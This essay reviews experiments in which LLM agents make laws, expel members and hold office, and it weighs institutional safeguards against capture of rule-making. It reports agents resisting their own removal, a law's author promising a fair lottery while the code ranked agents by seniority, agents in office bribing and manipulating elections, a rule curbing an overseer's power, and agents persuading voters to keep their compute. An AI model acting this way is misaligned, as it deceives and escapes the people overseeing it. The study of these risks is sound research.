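Agents often proposed expelling others but rarely passed such laws. Laws whose trial run named someone for removal made up 17 percent of all proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35 percent of catch limits. In the fatal condition, the agents proposed 118 such laws and passed two. Of the 118, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once. The only one of those 91 to pass removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That run was the only one of the 40 in which the community lasted without anyone starving. In the program's notes, the law's author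 promised a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Voters saw a one-sentence summary and the list of names.

Three agents could have voted out the other two and shared the lake, much as A, B and C could squeeze out D and E in the bay. If the agents had been using the law to secure a larger share of future catches, those spared by an expulsion law should have supported it, but they voted for such laws only 18 percent of the time. The agents who would be removed voted for them 6 percent of the time. Agents were also less likely to support expulsion laws they had written when they would be removed themselves. In runs without extended reasoning, they supported their own law in 66 percent of cases when the trial run picked other agents for expulsion and in 19 percent when it picked them.

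*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of agent communities, classes an action as self-preservation if its main aim is to avoid imminent harm, and as power-seeking if its aim is control or surplus beyond what short-term survival requires. The rule-writing agents' votes against their own removal fit the definition of self-preservation, and there is little sign of power-seeking.

Rehm then changed the fatal condition in three ways. Letting the models reason at length before acting raised success from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and all 11 successful communities had expelled members. Starting with 100 fish in the treasury also raised success to 27.5 percent, but ten of those 11 communities kept all five agents by passing laws to share the reserve. Letting one agent act as dictator and enact laws without a vote raised success to 15 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. The dictators' expulsion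 laws all took effect, but dictators passed slightly fewer laws per run than majorities did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of concentrated authority. Rehm appointed the dictators, so none had competed for the position.

#### Who appears on the ballot

Agents were far more willing to expel someone in a future round than immediately. Rehm took one real law from a run and changed when its expulsion clause would take effect. When it applied at once, the ballot named the victim and 8 percent of votes were in favor, compared with 55 percent when it applied in a future round and the ballot named nobody. About two thirds of the written reasons for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so the voters had not overlooked the clause. When Rehm showed them the complete program instead of a summary, approval fell to 4 percent for the immediate version and 35 percent for the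 delayed one.

Shepsle suspected that uncertainty about a rule's future effects protects the status quo in the US Senate. In the lake experiment, such uncertainty made a harsh rule easier to pass. Perhaps senators fear losing an advantage they already have, whereas these agents mainly objected to being named on the ballot. Whoever designs the ballot has a form of agenda control, and in this experiment the researcher designed it.

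The prompt had an even larger effect. In a separate test, agents facing fatal scarcity approved a law removing themselves on 34 percent of ballots. Adding a note that praised communal duty raised the figure to 91 percent, while one favouring self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Since one short note can reverse the agents' choices, the votes are weak evidence of a stable motive. The experiment is also limited to a single resource, and all five agents in a run were copies of the same model, so it reveals little about bargaining between agents that think differently.

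### Points for winning a vote

In another experiment, *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents had an explicit incentive to get their own laws passed. *NomicLaw* borrows the idea of a lawmaking game from *Nomic*, but its players cannot change the rules of the game itself. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a law for a dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. It then argues for its law and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. An agent whose law wins gets 10 points. If the vote is tied, or if every agent votes for itself, the agents get 5 points each.

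Hota and Jokinen ran ten open models on four dilemmas. Each model first played each dilemma once in a group of five copies of itself. All ten then played each dilemma together six times, totaling 120 rounds. In these mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, Llama 2 won 16, and Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Thirty rounds had no winner. Agents in mixed groups voted for themselves between 3 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model. In groups of copies, the rate was often much higher, reaching 87 percent for Llama 2.

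The points reward self-voting, so it may not show a desire for influence. If ten agents all vote for themselves, each gets 5 points, or 50 in total, whereas a round with a winner yields only 10. If one of them votes for a rival instead, the rival wins and that agent gets nothing. Permanent deadlock is therefore a high-scoring equilibrium. The copies of Llama 2 came close to it, though they may have preferred their own wording. Agents in the mixed groups mostly passed up these points.

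Agents could not secure control for later rounds, because winning brought points but no extra power, and the software never carried out a law. The experiment measures which models can persuade others and how they respond to a scoring system. The results for groups of copies are only descriptive, since each model played each dilemma once.

### Constitutions from votes and from search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents made for themselves with rules that a search program made for them. Six agents, all running on the model GPT-OSS-120B, played one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a shared pool, or trading. Every ten turns, an automated overseer eliminated the worst-performing agent.

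Some groups had no constitution. Others began with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose two amendments, which passed by simple majority. For the remaining groups, a language model had written constitutions before play began, testing each in the game and revising those that scored best. The score rose with productivity and survival, fell with conflict, and could not exceed about 0.6. Each combination of game and method had ten runs, and the shared-pool game had another 90 under three sets of payoffs, including the original.

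In that game, each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a shared pool, which is multiplied and split equally among the players. With six players and a multiplier of 1.5, each contributed token brings the group 1.5 tokens but returns only 0.25 to its contributor. With a multiplier of 0.75, each contribution loses a quarter of its value.

| Game | No constitution | Agents' own | From search |
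|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Shared pool, multiplier 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Shared pool, multiplier 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

For a multiplier of 1.5, the search had produced a constitution that required everyone to contribute all 10 tokens. When the multiplier was 0.75, that rule made agents waste tokens, and nobody could amend it. Agents who wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adjust.

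#### Penalties that nobody collected

The search also produced a rule that agents should pay a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum. None of the 30 self-governing groups adopted a similar rule. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that such groups are reluctant to punish their own members, and that this reluctance explains much of the difference in performance.

Their own data make this doubtful. The agents adopted penalties in 29 of the 30 runs, but wrote them as deductions for some authority to make, such as a 5 percent charge for contributing too little. No such authority existed, and the software never collected the charges. No agent in the shared-pool game spent a token on punishment under any constitution, so the punishment rule can only have worked as a threat. A simpler explanation is that an agent can obey "contribute 10 tokens" by itself, whereas a percentage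 charge needs someone to enforce it. The search also had the advantage of using the scoring formula, which the agents did not know. And the researchers had switched off the debate stage, so agents voted on proposals without discussing them.

One trading group came closer than the others to claiming authority over its overseer. It adopted a rule that no trader averaging at least 80 percent of its goals over five rounds could be eliminated, even if that trader was the worst performer. The overseer ignored the rule. The rule looks like an attempt to limit the overseer's power, but the agents may only have been answering the prompt, which had asked them to consider who was being eliminated and why.

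#### Drift without a contest

Rules can change greatly even if no agent tries to control them. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated 100 farms for 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. The agents that run the farms trade ingredients for beer, then decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on expansion. Each agent revises its own short constitution every round, and a new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that acquired it.

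All the farms began with a rule to send humans at least half of the beer, but by the last 20 rounds they sent about 6 percent. Some starting constitutions also barred trade with partners who would not share, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. Farms that kept more beer grew faster and passed on their rules. The revision prompt also encouraged agents to record which seeds grew well, and these notes could crowd out the sharing rule. No agent ever gained power over another agent's constitution, though a researcher who saw only the final constitutions might have suspected a takeover.

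### Agents in office

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) gave agents power from the start. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, in one of three invented systems of government. The "communist" system concentrated executive power, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and the "federal" one separated the branches of government. A different model then searched 28,112 segments of transcript for abuses of authority. A run counted as a failure if at least one segment met the threshold.

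| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that government structure matters more than the choice of model, provided the model is "below saturation", meaning it does not fail almost every time. This holds for Claude and GPT-5 mini. Their combined failure rate ranges from 20 percent in the socialist system to about 78 percent in the federal one, a gap of 58 points, while the two models' averages differ by only 21. Across all six models, however, the averages for the three systems differ by 21 points and those for the models by 57. The claim therefore depends on excluding the models that failed most often, and among these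 six, choosing a better model would have reduced failures more than choosing a better system.

The experiment also cannot show which part of a system made the difference, because the three systems differ in their offices, economies and number of agents (21 to 28). Each percentage comes from only eight to 12 runs. The automated judge was reasonably accurate. People who checked 200 segments agreed with 82 percent of its accusations, and it flagged 74 percent of the segments they considered corrupt.

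The researchers assigned every office, so most of this evidence is about how agents use power they already have. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) likewise reports agents exploiting unequal power and misrepresenting information to others. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru looked for 14 kinds of abuse. Two of them, manipulating elections and bending laws for private benefit, would suggest that agents were seeking lasting authority, but the failure rates combine these two with offences such as bribery and theft.

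### Putting a price on authority

None of these experiments offered an agent authority at a price. A clearer test would make agents choose between a payment now and control later. Rehm's lake could serve, with the dictator's position for sale instead of assigned. Suppose an agent may take 12 fish now or write the catch limits for the rest of the game, and that writing them would bring it 3 extra fish a round. With T rounds left, control is worth 3T fish, so it is worth more than the payment only if

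3T > 12, or T > 4

An agent that seeks authority for future advantage should take the fish when two rounds remain and choose control when ten remain, but an agent that only wants more fish would do the same. To tell these motives apart, researchers could also offer 3 extra fish a round without any authority, much as Bartling and colleagues compared keeping a decision with an equivalent lottery. Researchers could also offer the agent power over a rule that doesn't affect anyone's catch.

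| What drives the agent | Control, 2 rounds left | Control, 10 rounds left | Same fish without control, 10 rounds left | Control that brings no fish, 10 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fish that control will bring | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| A liking for control itself | May accept | Accepts | Accepts | May accept |
| Uses authority but does not seek it | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
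| Cues in the prompt | Varies with wording | Varies with wording | Varies with wording | Varies with wording |

An agent that turns down both long-term offers in the middle columns is probably shortsighted or bad at arithmetic, so its refusal of control would reveal little about its attitude to authority. Giving some agents the position for free would show how they use it when they did not seek it. Because the votes of Rehm's agents depended heavily on which note they saw, researchers would also need to repeat every choice in several neutral wordings and vary the order of the options.

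A harder problem is that an agent told to collect as many fish as possible is only following instructions when it buys control. Researchers could instead give it a fixed goal of 7 fish a round and guarantee it those fish, so that extra fish would be useless to it. If it still gave something up for control, it would meet the definition of power-seeking in *Human Values Matter*.

The same setup could test whether agents value entrenchment. If the other agents have an even chance each round of taking control back, ten rounds of control are worth about 6 fish instead of 30. An agent that calculates future advantage should then refuse to give up 12 fish for the position, but should be willing to give up as many as 24 to secure a position it already holds. These tests would need many more runs than most of these experiments had. With ten runs per choice, a rise from three purchases to six could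 easily be chance.

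## Making rule-setting authority harder to capture

An agent that would give up 12 fish to write the catch limits would offer less if it could change those limits by only a few fish, or if its control ended after two rounds. Safeguards for human institutions work similarly. They can reduce the gain from control (d in the value formula), shorten how long it lasts, make it harder to win, or stop anyone from using it alone.

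### Reducing the gain

The most direct safeguard is to limit what rule-makers may redistribute. Suppose the harbour guarantees each of the two crews at least 45 percent of the catch. Whoever writes the quota rule can then shift 10 percent of the yield instead of 30, so the value of control falls from 2.07R to 0.69R. Two equal rivals would together spend about 0.34R fighting over it instead of 1.03R. Evidence from share sales fits this reasoning. Dyck and Zingales found that buyers paid less for control of a company where the law protected small shareholders.

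A legislature can also limit the powers of a regulator it mistrusts. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, compared regulators who may pay a company from public funds with regulators who may only set a price that covers its average cost. Suppose customers buy 30 − p units at a price of p dollars, each unit costs $10 to make, and the company has fixed costs of $36. A regulator with public money can set the price at $10 and pay the $36. Without public money, the price must rise to $12, where 18 units earn exactly $36 above production costs. The higher price prevents two sales with a net benefit of about $2. But if a regulator who favored the company would have paid it $60, banning payments also prevents an overpayment of $24. In their model, the better choice depends on how much society loses from collusion and how well advocacy groups watch the regulator.

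Rule-makers can evade such limits by giving their friends a different kind of help. The oil refiners Stigler described preferred import quotas to cash, so a ban on cash would not have stopped them. A limit that covered every form of help would also block useful transfers, such as extra fishing quota for a crew that lost its boats in a storm.

#### Choosing before anyone knows who will benefit

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered how people would choose a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they would be on. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they compare the harm a person expects from decisions that go against him with the time and effort of reaching agreement. When a rule requires more votes to pass a decision, the expected harm falls, but agreement takes more time and effort.

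Suppose each of the five fishers expects to lose 15 tonnes to hostile decisions if three votes can pass a rule, 6 tonnes if it takes four, and nothing if it takes all five. Each also expects to lose the equivalent of 6 tonnes in reaching agreement among three, 12 among four, and 40 among all five. Requiring four votes gives the smallest total loss, 18 tonnes, compared with 21 for three votes and 40 for five. If nobody knows who will be in the majority, all five expect the same losses and have no reason to fight over how many votes to require.

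People usually know something about their future position, but a legislature can make that position less certain by having a rule take effect several years later. Delay can also make voters careless about who gets hurt, just as Rehm's agents were far more willing to expel someone later than immediately.

#### Freedom to leave

A crew that could earn 30 tonnes in another bay, after the cost of moving, would leave if it were allotted less where it was. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, and took control of the network with help from exchanges that voted with their customers' tokens. Within weeks, many users had moved to a copy called Hive, which reproduced their balances but left out the company's holdings, and Sun was left in control of a smaller community on Steem.

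Software is unusually easy to copy, whereas a fisher cannot copy a bay, and a company that leaves a shared technical standard loses its connection to everyone who stays. The freedom to leave also gives more protection to people who can move easily than to those who can't, and a company can use it to escape a rule that protects the public.

### Shortening control

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Control of the quota rule is worth 5.04R to a crew that expects a 0.99 probability of keeping it each year. If the rule expires after three years and the crew has no advantage in the next contest, the value falls to 0.85R. The clause reduces the value of control by less when that control is already insecure. At a yearly probability of 0.9, the value falls from 2.07R to 0.78R.

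Sunset clauses do not necessarily reduce the amount wasted on competing for control. If control lasted forever, it would be worth 6R, and two equal rivals would together spend 3R on a single contest. With a three-year limit, the loser could compete again every three years. The rivals would together spend only about 0.43R on each contest, but the discounted total would still be 3R.

The main weakness of sunset clauses is routine renewal. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. Each renewal may also give legislators a chance to demand money from whoever benefits from the law, as in McChesney's theory.

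### Making control harder to win

If a harbour picks its quota committee by lot, nobody can improve their chance of a seat by spending money. For decades, the fishers of Valença drew lots for fishing spots. From 1268 to 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, through alternating rounds of lots and votes, which made it hard to know in advance whom to bribe.

When members are drawn at random, a larger panel is less likely to start with a majority that favours one company. If 30 percent of the eligible people favour the company, the chance that they form a majority is about 16 percent on a panel of five, but less than 2 percent on a panel of 25. The company can still try to bribe or persuade members after the draw. Members who are new to the subject also depend on staff and experts for information, so influence may shift to whoever briefs them.

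A supermajority requirement makes control harder to win because a group must persuade more people. On a committee of five, raising the threshold from three votes to four means a new rule needs one more supporter, but it also lets someone who profits from the existing rule protect it with two votes instead of three.

### Voting rules that survive their own vote

A voting threshold offers no protection if the people it restrains can vote to lower it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a voting rule self-stable if a society using it would not vote to replace it. A threshold of s votes is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than s people prefer it to the current one.

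In their model, each person knows how likely he is to support a future proposal and wants the vote to go his way. He therefore wants the threshold for passing it to be the smallest number of supporters at which he is more likely than not to be one of them. Suppose A, B and C each support a proposal with probability 1/2, D with probability 3/8 and E with probability 3/16. If exactly two of the five support it, there is a 50.3 percent chance that A is one of them, so A wants a threshold of two. By the same reasoning, D wants a threshold of three and E wants four.

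| Number of votes | Chance that A is among that many supporters (same for B and C) | Chance for D | Chance for E | Who would replace this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 16% | 6% | All five, with 2 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 34% | 15% | D and E, with 3 |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 28% | A, B and C, with 2 |
| 4 | 89% | 81% | 52% | A, B, C and D, with 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | All five, with 4 |

In every row, the people who want a change have enough votes to make it, so no threshold is self-stable. The society could switch between two and three votes indefinitely.

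A separate rule for amendments solves the problem. If ordinary decisions need three votes and changing that threshold needs four, A, B and C cannot lower it alone, and only E wants to raise it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has at least one stable combination of a rule for ordinary decisions and a rule for amendments. They call it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same rule for both. But the familiar combination of a simple majority for laws and two thirds for amendments is unstable in some societies.

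California's two-thirds vote requirement for school bonds was especially unstable because a simple majority could change it through a ballot initiative. In 2000, 53.4 percent of voters approved an initiative that lowered the threshold to 55 percent.

Barbera and Jackson's model also shows that a rule chosen under uncertainty may not last once people learn where they stand, even if everyone considered it fair at the start. If the five fishers all thought they were equally likely to support future proposals, they would all choose a threshold of three. Once they learned the probabilities in the example, A, B and C would have the three votes they needed to lower it to two.

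#### When a large group ignores the clause

A unanimity requirement lets a single objector block any rule change, but it fails if a large group has the power to ignore it. If four of a harbour's five crews can overpower the fifth, they can change the quota rule even if the harbour's constitution requires unanimous consent.

The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required all 13 states to approve an amendment. In 1787, the drafters of its replacement declared that nine states would be enough to adopt it. The new government began work in 1789 with 11 states, and Rhode Island joined in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade. A small group can also get round a formal rule if it is rich or well organised, as the landowners in a captured democracy do.

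### Preventing anyone from acting alone

Another safeguard is to divide authority so that a company has to win over several officials. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows why this can work even if every regulator is willing to take bribes.

Suppose a company has two cost advantages that would justify a lower price. Hiding both is worth $8 million to the company, and hiding only one is worth $2 million. A single regulator who discovered both could demand up to $8 million to keep quiet, so the government would have to offer him that much for an honest report. If two regulators each discover one advantage, and neither knows what the other will report, one regulator's silence is worth $6 million to the company if the other also keeps quiet, but only $2 million if the other reports. A regulator who wants to be sure the company will pay can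 therefore ask for at most $2 million, so the government can keep both honest by offering each a reward of $2 million.

Laffont and Martimort note that their result depends on regulators making only such safe demands. A regulator who expected his colleague to keep quiet could ask for much more, and two who coordinated could act like a single regulator. Dividing authority also has a drawback when regulators behave honestly. In Martimort (1999), *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, adding a second regulator reduces the company's excess income but makes resource use less efficient.

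These results are theoretical, and the experiments with AI agents in office offer little support for them, because the system with separate branches did not consistently have less abuse than the others.

### Entrenchment protects bad rules too

Supermajorities and divided authority make rules harder to change, whether the rules serve the public or the people who captured them. Barbera and Jackson's theory predicts only which rules will survive, regardless of their merit.

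Suppose a good rule benefits the public by 10 units a year and a captured rule harms it by 10 units a year. Without entrenchment, good rules last ten years on average, and captured ones last four because their victims work to repeal them. With entrenchment, both last 40 years. The table gives the average value of a new rule to the public, ignoring discounting.

| Share of new rules that are good | Without entrenchment | With entrenchment |
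|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58 | 160 |
| 55% | 37 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 0 |
| 40% | 16 | −80 |

Entrenchment makes each rule more valuable to control, so interest groups will try harder to write it. If that effort reduced the share of good rules from 70 to 50 percent, entrenchment would lower the average value from 58 to zero, even though it looks attractive in the top row.

Making a regulator independent of politicians involves a similar choice. In a model by Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003), independence makes it harder for the current government to deter capture, but harder for a future government to change policy. A government that expects to lose the next election may therefore accept a greater risk of capture to make it harder for its successor to change policy.

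One response is to entrench the rules that let losers compete again, such as regular elections, and leave policies easier to change. Fidesz instead used cardinal laws to protect its policies on subjects such as farmland. But rivals disagree about which electoral rules are fair, and a party can entrench a biased electoral system in the name of protecting democracy.

### AgentCity

Several designs for governing AI agents combine these safeguards. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy for agents with different owners, in which agents make laws, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The laws are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that execute their own terms. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same three-way division of authority.

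The agents control only operational rules, such as how to divide a project into tasks and what budget each task gets. Humans write the procedures for making laws and the constitution above them, and agents can amend neither. Agents also cannot change how the system calculates their reputations, which limits what they could gain by capturing the legislature.

A proposal needs at least five sponsors. Each agent has one vote and ranks all the proposals. If at least 60 percent of agents vote, the proposal that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes. Software then rejects any law that breaks the constitution. Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose a deposit if the agent misbehaves.

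To find voting blocs, the system looks for agents with unusually similar rankings. Ruan and Zhang planned to test this with five agents that submit identical rankings, the easiest case to detect. They acknowledge that it may miss small groups or groups that coordinate only on important votes.

Giving each agent one vote also gives more votes to owners who can afford more deposits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. AgentCity records who owns each agent, but its voting rule counts agents rather than owners.

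The human judges have their own safeguards, including deposits and a ban on judging cases that involve their own agents. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing a majority of the panel would cost 67 to 80 percent of a project's value and conclude that this makes bribery irrational. But someone who could seize the whole project would still gain 20 to 33 percent of its value. Ruan and Zhang also accept that the design has no defence if most of the agents and the human judges are all corrupt.

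AgentCity remains a proposal. When Ruan and Zhang published it in April 2026, the main experiments were still running, and they described all their claims as hypotheses. They had completed only small pilots with five agents, which showed the experiment was feasible. The full test uses 200 agents over 200 rounds, but fixed decision rules replace the human judges, so it cannot show whether real people would judge well or resist bribes.

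### Voting on an agent's computing power

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people an agent affects decide how much computing power it gets. In each period, people contribute a special currency for or against the agent. If support is high enough, the agent receives a licence with a computing budget and an expiry date, and the hardware stops the agent when either runs out. Voters cannot raise the budget above a safety ceiling set by outside evaluators.

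The voting formula favours many small contributors over one large one. For each side, it adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. Five supporters who give 4 each, or 20 in total, produce (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One opponent who gives 36 produces 6² = 36, so the supporters win by 64. If 64 meets the required margin, the agent may run.

This works only if each contributor is a different person acting independently. If the opponent could split the 36 equally among three false identities, the opposing total would rise to 108 and stop the agent. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system verifies identities.

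The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about what people know and how they coordinate, the decision depends on how many people support or oppose the agent and how strongly, not on wealth alone. It does not test the mechanism with people or a working agent. It also excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, on the grounds that a vote is inappropriate for them.

#### An agent that persuades its voters

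The agent has no vote, but it may be able to influence the people who do by persuading them directly, creating a false impression of public support, or behaving well only while it builds a reputation. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. Ordinary models of public funding do not have this problem because a proposed project, such as a bridge, cannot influence the people deciding whether to fund it.

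The formula makes broad persuasion especially valuable. If the agent goes from five supporters to ten, each giving 4, its support rises from 100 to 400. Taking square roots reduces a rich opponent's influence, but it also favors an agent that can talk to thousands of people at once. The safety ceiling still limits how much computing power the agent can gain, but it could keep winning renewals within that limit.

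The proposed defences are only partial. Under one proposal, the company running the agent posts a bond that it loses if an investigation confirms harm, whatever the voters think. Hardware can record which model ran and how much computing power it used, but not whether the result was harmful, so someone must judge that. Whoever holds the key that signs licences also has great power over the agent.

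### Influence over shared infrastructure

Agents could also gain lasting influence without a vote. They increasingly rely on shared tool directories, marketplaces and reputation scores, some of which other agents help to build. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of tools available to agents through MCP that show signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later.

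Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate capture" for when some agents gain disproportionate influence over this infrastructure and then use it to strengthen their position. Suppose two equally good agents have 11 and 10 favourable reviews, and a directory sends 80 percent of new customers to the one with more. If each of the next 100 customers leaves a favourable review, the totals become 91 and 30. A newcomer then sees what looks like strong evidence that the first agent is better.

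Something similar could happen with wealth, if agents that negotiate better earn more money and use it to buy more computing power. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable agents got better deals, but the rest of the loop is a prediction. They say nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale.

Their suggested remedies include linking every agent to a verified person, limiting how much reputation an agent can accumulate, and resetting scores. In the directory example, the operator could send some customers to randomly chosen agents to give newcomers a chance to earn reviews. These measures are easiest to apply where one organisation runs the infrastructure. On the open internet, no organisation has the authority to impose them on every agent, and few of the necessary shared systems exist. If governments or companies created a single issuer of agent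 identities, control of it would be valuable too, because the issuer could decide which agents took part.
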